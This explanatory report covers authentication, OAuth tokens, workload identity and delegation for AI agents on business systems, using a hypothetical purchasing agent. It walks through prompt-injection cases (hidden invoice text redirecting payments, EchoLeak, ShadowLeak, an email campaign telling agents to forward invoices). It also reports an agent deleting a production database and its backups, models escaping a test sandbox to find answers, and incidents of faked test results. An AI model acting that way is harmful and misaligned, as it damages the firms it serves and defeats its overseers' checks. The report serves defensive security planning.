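# Memory, authentication and permissions for AI agents on business systems

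## How an agent reaches business systems

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling other software and reading the results. A chatbot leaves it to a person to decide whether to act on its text, while an agent's output can make other software search a mailbox, change a customer record or prepare a payment. Companies connect agents to their own systems mostly with existing sign-on services, access tokens and lists of permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online sign-in), treats an agent that contacts other systems as a client application, much like a web or mobile app, and starts from the established practice for those apps. Most of that practice also works for agents, but problems arise because nobody specifies an agent's sequence of actions in advance.

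### One run of a purchasing agent

In a hypothetical firm with 500 employees, the IT department has connected an AI purchasing agent to 12 applications. The three most important are the mailbox that suppliers write to, the database of supplier records (contacts, terms, bank details) and the payment system, where the agent can draft payments but a person in finance releases the money.

When a purchasing clerk asks an agent to deal with the new invoices, the agent's software assembles a single text from the firm's standing instructions, the clerk's request, a description of every tool the agent can use, and notes from earlier runs. This text, called the context, is the only information the model has apart from what it learned in training.

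To list unread mail, the model replies with text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its arguments. This is a tool call, and it is only a proposal because the model cannot access the mailbox directly. Ordinary software extracts the call from the model's output and can refuse it or pass it on. If the call goes ahead, a connector (the software link to that application) sends it to the mail system with an access token, a credential that shows what the sender may do. The mail system checks the token and returns the messages. The agent's software adds them to the context and runs the model again.

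The context now includes an invoice for €8,400 from a supplier, Halden Packaging, with a covering note that mentions a new bank account. The model proposes looking up Halden's record. After receiving the record, it proposes changing the account number, then drafting a payment, and finally writes the clerk a summary. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop in general terms. The agent receives instructions and fetches more material based on them, and the model processes that material. The agent may fetch more material several times before it produces an answer.

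The software saves a note that outlasts the run, such as "Halden Packaging has changed banks, pay the new account." Products vary widely in how they store such notes, but the next run's context will contain the note and probably not the email it came from.

### What travels over the connector

Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets an agent's software, the MCP client, use the tools and data an MCP server offers. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). The protocol's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July announcement of a new revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds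 download the same package repeatedly, so this figure is a better measure of how far the protocol has spread than of how many people use it.

A tool call under that revision is a small web request. Shortened, and with the purchasing agent's details filled in, one looks like this:

```
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_supplier

{"name": "get_supplier",
 "arguments": {"supplier": "Halden Packaging"}}
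```

The top lines of each request contain the token and the names of the operation and the tool, and the bottom part contains the arguments. Because every request includes its own token and identifies the calling software, the server does not have to keep a session open between calls. Any continuity in a task comes from the agent's side, or from a reference number that a tool returns and the model passes back later.

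Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the application running the agent creates a separate client for each server and that the full conversation stays in that application. If each of the firm's 12 applications has a server, the agent's software runs 12 clients, and each server receives only what its own client sends. This keeps supplier mail away from the calendar server, which doesn't need it. But a request to change Halden's account number then reaches the supplier database with a valid token and without the conversation that led to it. The request looks the same whether the clerk asked for the change or a sentence in a stranger's email prompted it.

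### Tokens and sign-on

A request must pass two checks before it reaches the supplier record. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Saltzer and Schroeder defined both terms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), along with the "principal", the entity that holds the permissions and is therefore the unit of accountability. When an agent acts for someone, the system has to authenticate both parties. The agent's software must prove that it is the program it claims to be. The system must also establish who the user is and, as South stresses, that the user meant to give the agent these particular permissions.

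The crude way to let software act for a user is to give it the user's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, described several problems with this. The software has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs. The user cannot revoke one program's access without revoking access for all of them. A breach of any one program exposes everything the password protects. It has become common for people to give agents their personal and work logins, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity.

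OAuth, the family of standards to which Hardt's document belongs, puts a token in place of the password. His example is a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner of the photos signs in at a server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token for the photos. The printing service never sees the password. For the purchasing agent the parts are these:

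| OAuth term | What it means | At the purchasing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | The party that can grant access | The clerk, or the firm itself |
| Client | The software that wants access | The agent's software |
| Authorization server | The service that issues tokens | The firm's sign-on service |
| Resource server | The protected system, which accepts tokens | The MCP server in front of the supplier database |
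| Access token | A credential, usually short-lived, that goes with each request | A token for supplier records |
| Refresh token | A longer-lived credential that obtains new access tokens | Stays with the agent's software, which sends it only to the authorization server |
| Scope | A label for a class of permitted operations | suppliers:read, suppliers:write |

A plain access token works for anyone who holds it, so it should expire soon. A token also has an audience, the one system that should accept it. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, a server must accept only tokens issued for it, so a payment system should reject a token issued for the calendar.

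OAuth does not define specific scopes. Whoever runs the authorization server defines them, and the protected system has to enforce them. If the supplier database supports only suppliers:read and suppliers:write, the firm cannot use scopes to let the agent correct a supplier's phone number without also letting it change the supplier's bank account.

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft successor to OAuth 2.0 on which MCP builds, explains that the authorization server evaluates its policies when it creates a token. After that, if the token itself spells out the permitted access, the protected system only has to check that the token is valid. This saves ordinary software a great deal of work. But the server might decide at nine o'clock to let the purchasing agent edit supplier records, before the agent has opened Halden's mail.

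OpenID Connect, a companion standard to OAuth, establishes who a user is, which OAuth alone does not. In a company, the identity provider does this. It is the central sign-on service that confirms users' identities to other systems. It creates an "assertion", the term in NIST's *Glossary* for a statement about a login, and sends it to the application that relies on it. Each of the firm's 500 employees can then use one account for all 12 applications, and when the clerk leaves, an administrator has one account to close. Whether closing it also stops the agent depends on whose account the agent was using.

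### Instructions inside the data

Suppose Halden's covering note had contained one more sentence, in white letters on a white background, telling any system that processed the invoice to move every other supplier's payments to the account below as well. The clerk would not notice it, but the model would receive it like any other sentence, because a connector that extracts the text of an email drops the colour. Text in material an agent reads that the agent obeys as if it were an instruction from its user is called a prompt injection. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives another example in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview.

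Earlier systems also mixed commands with data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. AT&T fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, a design that became standard in the 1980s (Schneier on Security, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, 2024). Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never treats the input as a command.

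A language model has no separate channel for data. The firm's instructions, the clerk's request, Halden's mail and the saved notes all reach it as one sequence of tokens (word fragments, unrelated to access tokens), and the model computes which token is likely to come next. Developers can label the mail as data, and they can train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles one. These measures make attacks harder, but the labels are part of the same sequence as the mail, and training only makes the model likely to treat data as data, whereas a parameterised query guarantees it. A model may therefore tell instructions from data correctly nearly every time and still not be reliable enough for a security design to depend on.

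David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged outsider tricks into acting on his behalf. System designers should therefore assume that a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. The purchasing firm, for example, should plan as if any supplier might edit the supplier database.

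He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractively simple but awkward here, because a purchasing agent that loses its write access as soon as it opens supplier mail cannot do its job. The firm has to restore some of that access, subject to a check outside the model, and doing so is most of the practical difficulty.

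### Why a service account is a poor guide

Companies have long given programs their own logins, known as service accounts. A nightly job that copies invoices between systems would have one. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* says that a service account connects one workload to one system under a fixed assumption of trust, while an agent picks its tools at run time.

An unneeded permission is a greater risk with an agent than with the nightly job. If the job could write to every supplier record, although its code only touches the invoice list, that would be sloppy, but the extra permission would lie idle unless someone stole the credential or found a flaw in the code. A reviewer could also work out from the code which calls the job makes. The agent has no such code to review. If each of the 12 applications offered just three operations, there would be 36⁵, or about 60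 million, possible sequences of five calls. Most would be nonsense, and the model will usually choose a sensible one. But its choice depends on the text in its context, and in a purchasing department outsiders write much of that text. A sentence in an email might therefore lead the agent to use a permission it never needed.

Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. NIST warns that agents with broad instructions can try several routes to a goal and, if they have broad access, may use tools or data nobody expected them to use, or even delete entire datasets.

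The standard response is least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the permissions its task needs. Security engineers have taught it since the 1970s. It assumes that somebody can say in advance what those permissions are. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry, among other questions, how to apply it to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The firm can rule out some permissions without predicting what the agent will do. The purchasing agent never has to delete a supplier or release a payment, so the firm can deny it both permissions today. Permission to change a supplier's bank details is harder to rule out, because suppliers do change banks and the agent's job includes updating their records, but this is also the operation a fraudster would pick first.

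South considers OAuth, an existing standard, adequate for an agent that works inside one company while its user waits for the result, but weaker once the agent runs unattended, enters other organisations' systems or serves several people at once. The purchasing agent initially works inside one company while its user waits, but it will run unattended once someone schedules it to run overnight.

Anyone setting up or auditing such an agent needs to know who is acting, what the agent may do, and what it carries forward in memory. A single bad payment raises all three questions. Say finance finds out in January that the €8,400 went to an account Halden never owned. The database log may show the clerk, the agent, or the agent acting for the clerk, and the investigation will go very differently in each case. Someone will also ask why an email was enough to change a bank account. The note about the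 new account is still in the agent's memory, so the payment for Halden's next invoice could go to the wrong account too.

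## Estimating the harm an agent's access allows

The purchasing agent could cost the firm far more than the €8,400 that went to the wrong account. The upper limit depends mainly on the agent's access, so the firm can work it out before the first run by listing what the agent can read, what it can change and where it can send things.

### Listing what the agent can reach

The list should follow the tools and credentials, not the job description. If the supplier connector offers a delete operation that the agent has never used, the operation still belongs on the list. For five of the 12 applications, the firm might write down this:

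| Application | Read | Change | Send | Can outsiders put text into it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | All supplier mail | Move and delete messages | Mail to any address | Yes, anyone with the address |
| Supplier database | Contacts, terms, bank details | All of these | Nothing | Through details the agent copies from mail |
| Payment system | Past and pending payments | Payment drafts | Money, after a person in finance releases it | Through invoice references |
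| Contract folder | Prices, signed contracts | Nothing | Sharing links | Yes, suppliers upload documents |
| Calendar | Staff appointments | Appointments | Invitations to outside guests | Yes, through invitations |

The last column matters because anyone who can get text into an application can get it into the agent's context. The "send" column is the easiest to get wrong, because data can leave through tools that don't seem to send anything. An agent that can invite an outside guest to a meeting can paste a price list into the description. An agent can also leak data through a web address that its software loads, because the address can contain the data.

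A list of permissions covers only the harm an agent can do with the access the firm gave it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Those models were working on a hacking exercise, unlike a purchasing agent, but a very capable agent might still find access the firm did not give it.

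### Finding dangerous combinations

An agent that can both read supplier mail and edit supplier records is a risk, even though most entries in the table look harmless alone. Reading the mail would be no threat if the agent could do nothing else, and editing the records is part of its job.

Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in 1988 to describe a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could tell it where to save their debugging output. One user told it to save the output to the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Every permission check worked as designed, but the compiler used its own authority for a request that should have had only the user's.

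The purchasing agent is in the compiler's position whenever it opens supplier mail. To find every such case, the firm lists the operations that the agent can perform but an outsider who writes to it cannot. Text from all 12 applications ends up in one context, so outsiders who can write into any one application may be able to trigger every operation on the list. The firm therefore doesn't have to check all 66 pairs of applications.

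The programmer Simon Willison offers a quicker test, for data theft only. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data. The purchasing agent's mailbox alone gives it all three.

Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The firm can't remove supplier mail, so it might let the agent write only to addresses in the supplier database. But the agent can edit that database. An agent following a hidden instruction could add a new contact for Halden Packaging and then mail a competitor's prices to that contact, and both steps would be within the rules. The firm would have to keep the list of permitted addresses somewhere the agent cannot change.

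An agent without the full trifecta can still do serious damage. An attacker can redirect Halden's payments if the agent reads outside text and has permission to change a bank account, even if no private data leaves the firm. The agent can also delete the supplier database without any outsider being involved.

The documented cases differ in how the access was misused. An agent may follow instructions injected into content it reads, a thief may use the agent's credentials without involving the agent, or the agent may make a mistake that nobody prompted. Companies need to estimate the harm from each separately because the remedies barely overlap. Training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token. A token that expires quickly gives a thief less time, but an agent can still delete a database in seconds.

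### Content that misleads the agent

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step. Copilot could read the victim's email and any file the victim could open, but it could not send email. The attacker had no account at the victim's company and sent one message containing instructions. They were phrased like an ordinary business request so that Microsoft's injection filter would miss them.

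The attack took effect only when the victim asked Copilot a question about work and Copilot's search pulled the message into the context along with internal documents. Copilot's answer included an image address containing confidential details. The victim's software loaded the image automatically, with no click needed, and a Microsoft service that the software trusted passed the request on to the attacker.

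Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published its research on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, but it was Aim's researchers who took the data. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, treats it as an extended variant of attacks on a dozen earlier products, and as another case of the trifecta.

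Severity scores don't help much in estimating the harm. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score depends on whose Copilot the attacker reached, although an attacker could do far more harm with a finance director's files than with an intern's.

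The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The request that carried the data out came from the provider's servers, so the victim's company might find no trace of it in its own browser and device logs, and an audit of only the traffic leaving the office would miss it.

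Copilot had a comparable flaw in 2026. Researchers at Varonis chained three bugs into an attack called SearchLeak, in which one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could expose emails, calendar entries and indexed files (The Hacker News, *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, 2026). Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 this time, lower than the database's 7.5, but also labelled it critical. According to the security aggregator ThreatCluster, Microsoft repaired its servers in early June, and nobody had seen the attack outside the researchers' demonstration.

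Criminals have also tried prompt injection on AI agents very like the purchasing agent. On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed a wave of fake invoices for about $88,000 each, mostly addressed to financial controllers. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, explains that the visible text was ordinary invoice fraud, with an invented email thread and a discount about to expire. In invisible characters, the emails also instructed any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its attachment to an address that looked like the company's own accounts-payable department.

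Sublime tried the message on several models. Some responses left out the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some identified it as an injection and recommended reporting it. Trent reports no loss, but the campaign is a useful test of a firm's list. The instruction did not request private data, and the forwarding address was inside the target's own domain, so a ban on mail to outside addresses would not have stopped it. An invoice sent to accounts payable from a colleague's mailbox also looks more trustworthy than one from a stranger.

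### Credentials that someone steals

Drift was an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. To pass the leads on, it held OAuth tokens for those companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records, and at other services. Intruders had access to the development platform of Drift's maker, Salesloft, between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott.

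From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce accounts. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that a script automated the work for each victim and that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Salesforce's platform answered the requests because the tokens were valid, not because of a flaw in the platform.

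Customers learned of the problem slowly. On 20 August Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but did not say the tokens had been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google published its warning on 26 August. Two days later *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift. The thieves also had tokens for Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, and OpenAI. Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled its Drift integration, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace, according to the cloud security company Wiz.

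The thieves did not need the Drift chatbot's language model, and the theft would have gone the same way if Drift had been an ordinary plug-in. The theft was so large because one supplier held working credentials for hundreds of companies. A firm's list should therefore include who stores each token, as well as what the token gives access to.

A similar break-in at Vercel, a web-hosting company, became known on 21 April 2026. Attackers compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool, and reached Vercel's internal systems through access that an employee had given the tool, according to *AI Agents*, a blog post by Kiteworks, which sells data security. An IT department that lists only the agents it set up would miss this kind of connection.

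### Mistakes without an attacker

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) recounts an incident, reported by The Guardian, at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, one of the company's AI coding agents, a Claude Opus model running in the code editor Cursor, was supposed to be working in a test environment. It ran into a credential problem and sent a delete command to the live system, which destroyed the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

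Reservations disappeared, and the rental businesses that used the software could not work as usual. PocketOS took over two days to restore its system. It recovered some of the data from a three-month-old copy kept elsewhere, so it permanently lost some recent records. The agent's access allowed it to delete live data and also extended to the backups. No prompt injection or stolen token was involved. In the purchasing firm's table, the "change" column should include backups wherever the agent's credentials extend to them.

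One such case shows that the harm is possible, but not how common it is. Cyera collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, AI-safety research, the security press and online threads where practitioners discuss failures. Its researchers Halamish and Tokarev used a series of prompts to a Claude model to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases relevant to companies and highlighted 188 of them.

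Cyera sells data security, and by July it was using *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) to promote a product for controlling agents. It therefore has a commercial reason to find many incidents. That doesn't make the incidents false, but the figure of 188 is questionable for other reasons. Halamish and Tokarev first define it as cases in which autonomous systems caused direct harm without an outside attacker, and later as cases that involved production environments. These definitions differ, because an agent can damage a developer's laptop without an attacker and without touching production. Their published categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344.

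The collection's boundaries are also loose. It includes stalled robotaxis and a leak of customer records at Sears that involved a publicly accessible database. Many of the examples are bug reports from a single user. The individual cases are more useful than the total because they suggest what to look for. Of the 137 incidents of real-world damage, 65 involved deletion, the largest group, but 23 involved damage that nobody could see at first, such as invented records or faked test results. A purchasing agent that fills in a missing tax number with a plausible one would belong in the group of 23, and a backup would preserve the error.

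### How much a stolen token exposes

The firm can put a rough figure on theft with simple arithmetic. Suppose a thief steals an access token that lasts an hour, and can make 10 reads a second, each returning one record. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the thief gets at most 36,000 records. In general, if the system holds N records, the thief makes r reads a second for t seconds, and each read returns k records, then

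```
records exposed ≤ the smaller of N and r × k × t
```

Ten calls a second is a plausible guess. One of the runaway agents in Cyera's collection made 2.3 million calls over a weekend, or about 13 a second if it ran for 48 hours.

Suppose the token gives access to the mail of all 500 employees, with 20,000 messages each, or 10 million in total. The mailbox that suppliers write to holds 30,000 messages. A thief who also steals the refresh token, and can pass as the agent's software, can keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the access. It is reasonable to assume that this takes ten days, since the Drift thieves were active for at least that long.

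| What the thief has | Reads per second | Time | Messages exposed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token, all mail | 10 | 1 hour | 36,000 |
| Access token, all mail, with a rate limit | 1 | 1 hour | 3,600 |
| Refresh token too, all mail | 10 | 10 days | 8,640,000 |
| Refresh token too, all mail, with a rate limit | 1 | 10 days | 864,000 |
| Refresh token too, supplier mailbox only | 10 | 10 days | 30,000 |

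The refresh token multiplies the exposure by 240, and a limit of one read a second divides it by 10. Narrowing the scope to the supplier mailbox caps the loss, however long the thief goes unnoticed. For a small system, it may be the only one of these measures that helps. If the supplier database has 4,000 records, the thief can copy all of them in under seven minutes, so a one-hour token expires too late to protect any of them.

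An estimate that counts each read as one record can be far too low, because many systems return results in pages. At 100 messages a page, 36,000 reads an hour return 3.6 million messages. A rate limit should therefore count records as well as requests.

Even a correct count of records can understate the harm. According to Krebs on Security, the Drift thieves searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud and the data-storage company Snowflake. A message containing a working cloud key counts as one record, but it might give access to a system with millions more.

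When an agent can change data, the firm can estimate the harm in money instead of the number of records. Suppose the hidden sentence in Halden's note had worked and the agent had changed the bank details of all the other suppliers. If 400 of them were due an average of €8,400 in the next payment run, €3.36 million would go to the fraudster unless the person releasing the payments noticed. That person would see familiar names and plausible amounts. If the database accepted only three changes of bank details a day, one day's changes would put about €25,200 of that run at risk.

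### What incident reports cannot show

These figures estimate how bad a failure could be. Estimating how likely one is would require a failure rate per hour of use or per task, which incident reports don't provide because they record failures but omit the hours in which agents worked without trouble.

Surveys have the same gap. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. A company that saw one failure in a week counts towards the 65% as much as one that sees ten a day. Suppose, for simplicity, that every company had run its agents for the same number of hours, that failures happened at random and that the companies noticed them all. The same 65% would then imply about one failure in 950 hours if each company had run its agents for 1,000 hours, but one in 95,000 if each had run them for 100,000.

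Trends are also hard to interpret. Cyera found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to companies adopting coding agents. If use grew faster than incidents, the number of incidents per hour of use fell even as the total rose. They also think companies leave many incidents unreported, especially leaked secrets and excessive permissions that someone quietly corrected. O'Flaherty (2026), in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, mentions reports that the agent breaches under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic might number in the tens of thousands, which would be far more than any public collection contains.

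Prompt injection has the opposite problem, with many demonstrations and few known victims. In *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026), the security company Darktrace put the number of confirmed victims at only a handful. Attacks may be rare, they may usually fail, or victims may not notice them. EchoLeak's victims would have had little to notice. ShadowLeak's 100% success rate in testing doesn't show which explanation is right, because it covers only attacks that researchers chose to make and doesn't measure how often criminals try.

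The purchasing firm can estimate the agent's error rate from its own runs, but it will need a lot of them. If the agent handles 300 invoices without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level), which at 100 invoices a week would mean an average of one mishandled invoice a week. Those 300 invoices are also weak evidence of how well the agent resists fraud, because a fraudster can keep rewriting the email until one version works.

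## Giving the agent its own identity

When finance looks up who changed Halden's account number, the supplier database shows only the owner of the credential used to make the change. If the agent used the clerk's password, the record shows the clerk, who cannot easily prove otherwise. So the firm has to decide what the agent logs in with before connecting it to anything.

| Credential | Whom the database records | What a thief gets | How the firm cuts the agent off |
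|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's password | The clerk | Everything the clerk can reach | Changes the clerk's password |
| A shared service account | The account, whichever program used it | Everything any of those programs can reach | Interrupts all of them |
| A static API key | The key | Whatever the key opens, until someone replaces it | Replaces the key everywhere it is stored |
| The agent's own identity | The agent, and the clerk too if the token names both | This agent's access, often for minutes | Disables this agent |

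### Borrowed logins and fixed keys

NIST calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts, mainly because it destroys accountability. In payments and health care, an organisation may have to prove who authorized a transaction, and it can't if a person and a program use the same login. An agent on the clerk's own laptop causes the same problem even if nobody shares a password, because it runs under the clerk's account. It can open whatever the clerk can, and may leave fixed credentials in local files. The IT department also has no central list of such agents. NIST expects people to keep running agents locally, and suggests confining them to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can access.

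A service account keeps the agent's actions separate from the clerk's, but the company then loses the link between the person who authorized an action and the agent that performed it. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI*, the documentation for a commercial sign-on product, raises this objection.

An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who has the string can use it, and it usually opens the whole service. NIST notes that people leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. This is worse with an agent because it reads files. If the agent can open a file that contains the key, an instruction hidden in an email could lead it to paste the key into a reply.

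*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) forbids giving the model access to any credential. The software around the model should hold the credentials and attach them to calls. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Yaron Sheffer had asked for this rule in a review in June. Bu (2026), in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, agreed and suggested that the software should also be able to refuse the model's requests.

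Static keys are still common. IAMDevBox, a website for developers, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. Open-source collections contain many abandoned experiments, so the percentages could be quite different for servers that businesses use.

A firm can give an agent one permanent identity or a new one for each run. With a permanent identity, the firm sets permissions once and can search a year of records under one name. A per-run identity is less useful to a thief, but at 100 runs a week the firm would collect 5,200 names a year and need a way to link them to the same agent. Booth and colleagues asked in February, without settling the question, whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. Kasselman and colleagues combine the two approaches, with one stable identifier for each agent,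 credentials that expire quickly, and a separate reference number in the logs for each transaction or request. Sheffer pointed out that the identifier has to stay on record after the firm retires the agent, because an investigator may need it.

### Proving identity without a stored secret

A password or key must be stored somewhere, and protecting it usually takes another password or key. Workload identity avoids this problem by having the computing platform confirm the identity of each workload, or running program. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. An IETF working group called WIMSE is writing more general standards of the same kind, under which a SPIFFE name is a valid identifier.

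When the purchasing agent's software starts, it has no credential, so it requests one from a SPIRE component on the same machine. In a check called attestation, SPIRE uses information from the operating system and the cloud platform, rather than the program's own claims, to identify the machine, the software package the program came from and the account that launched it. If the results match an entry that an administrator registered, SPIRE issues a certificate for a name such as spiffe://firm.example/purchasing-agent, along with a private key that lets the program prove the certificate is its own.

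The certificate might last an hour. Before it expires, SPIRE repeats the check and issues a new certificate and key, a process called rotation. The agent's software presents the certificate, instead of a stored secret, to the authorization server and gets an access token in return.

Attestation depends on how carefully the administrator wrote the entry. If the entry accepts any program on a certain server, every program on that server can obtain the agent's name. Attestation also covers only the program, not what the model has read, so the purchasing agent's certificate remains valid after the agent opens a hostile email.

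The method also depends on the firm running the agent itself. Sheffer warned that workload identity fits agents that a company builds and manages much better than agents it buys or rents, because the company may be unable to attest a vendor's agent or install credentials in it. A firm of 500 people may well rent its purchasing agent, and it then has to rely on the vendor to protect the agent's credentials, much as Drift's customers relied on Salesloft.

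The firm's own programs can at least avoid storing keys for outside services by using workload identity federation. A program shows the outside service the identity that its own platform issued and gets back a short-lived token. The minutes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) link to instructions for this from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake.

### Binding a token to its holder

An ordinary access token works for anyone who copies it. Two standards prevent this by tying the token to a private key that stays with the agent's software.

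Mutual TLS builds on the encryption that protects web connections. Normally only the server shows a certificate, but with mutual TLS the agent's software shows one too. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of that certificate in the token, and the supplier database rejects the token if it arrives over a connection with a different certificate. This fails when a gateway ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, because the database then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

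DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) puts the proof in each request instead of in the connection. The agent's software signs a short statement of the request's address, type and time. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key, so the database can check the signature even if the request came through several gateways. Someone who intercepts a signed request could still try to resend it, so the receiving system has to reject old or repeated statements.

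A thief with an ordinary refresh token could take an estimated 8.64 million messages from the firm's mail in ten days, but a thief with a bound token and no key could take none. It is less clear how much binding would have helped Drift's customers, because the intruders were inside the supplier's systems and might have found the keys stored next to the tokens. Hardware that never releases a private key reduces this risk, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend it where available but do not require it.

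Neither standard protects against a misled agent. If Halden's covering note misleads the model into changing the bank account, the agent's software signs the request with the right key, and the token is valid and has the right audience. Every check passes because the request does come from the purchasing agent.

### Delegation through two agents

The database should record both the agent and the clerk who asked for the work. Under impersonation, the agent's token names only the clerk, so the database can't distinguish the agent's actions from the clerk's. Under delegation, the token names the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor. South reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and argues for delegation instead. The OAuth Token Exchange standard (RFC 8693, 2020) supports both impersonation and delegation.

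Suppose the firm adds a second agent, the records agent, which looks up and edits supplier records for the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent would send it a token like this one (real tokens give the expiry time as a count of seconds):

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.firm.example",
  "sub":   "clerk-27",
  "act":   {"sub": "purchasing-agent"},
  "aud":   "records-agent",
  "scope": "suppliers:read suppliers:write",
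  "exp":   "09:10"
}
```

The "iss" line names the issuer, which is the firm's authorization server. The "sub" line names the clerk as the subject, and the "act" line names the purchasing agent as the actor. The "aud" line names the records agent as the audience, so only that agent should accept the token.

The records agent can't send this token to the supplier database, which has a different name. Instead it returns the token to the authorization server together with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token with the database as the audience. The server checks both and issues one. Over the whole task, three tokens carry the clerk's authority:

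| | Clerk to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to records agent | Records agent to supplier database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | clerk-27 | clerk-27 | clerk-27 |
| Actor | None | purchasing-agent | records-agent, with purchasing-agent listed inside it |
| Audience | purchasing-agent | records-agent | supplier-database |
| Scope | suppliers:read, suppliers:write, payments:draft | suppliers:read, suppliers:write | suppliers:read |
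| Expires | 10:00 | 09:10 | 09:05 |

If a hidden sentence in a supplier's document misleads the records agent, the agent cannot draft a payment, because the token it received doesn't include payments:draft. But it can still change a bank account, even though the last token in the table is read-only, because the token it received includes suppliers:write and the authorization server will exchange it for one that allows writing. The read-only token limits what someone could do after stealing it from the database's side. To limit the records agent itself, the purchasing agent's software has to pass it a token with fewer permissions, which for a simple lookup should be only suppliers:read.

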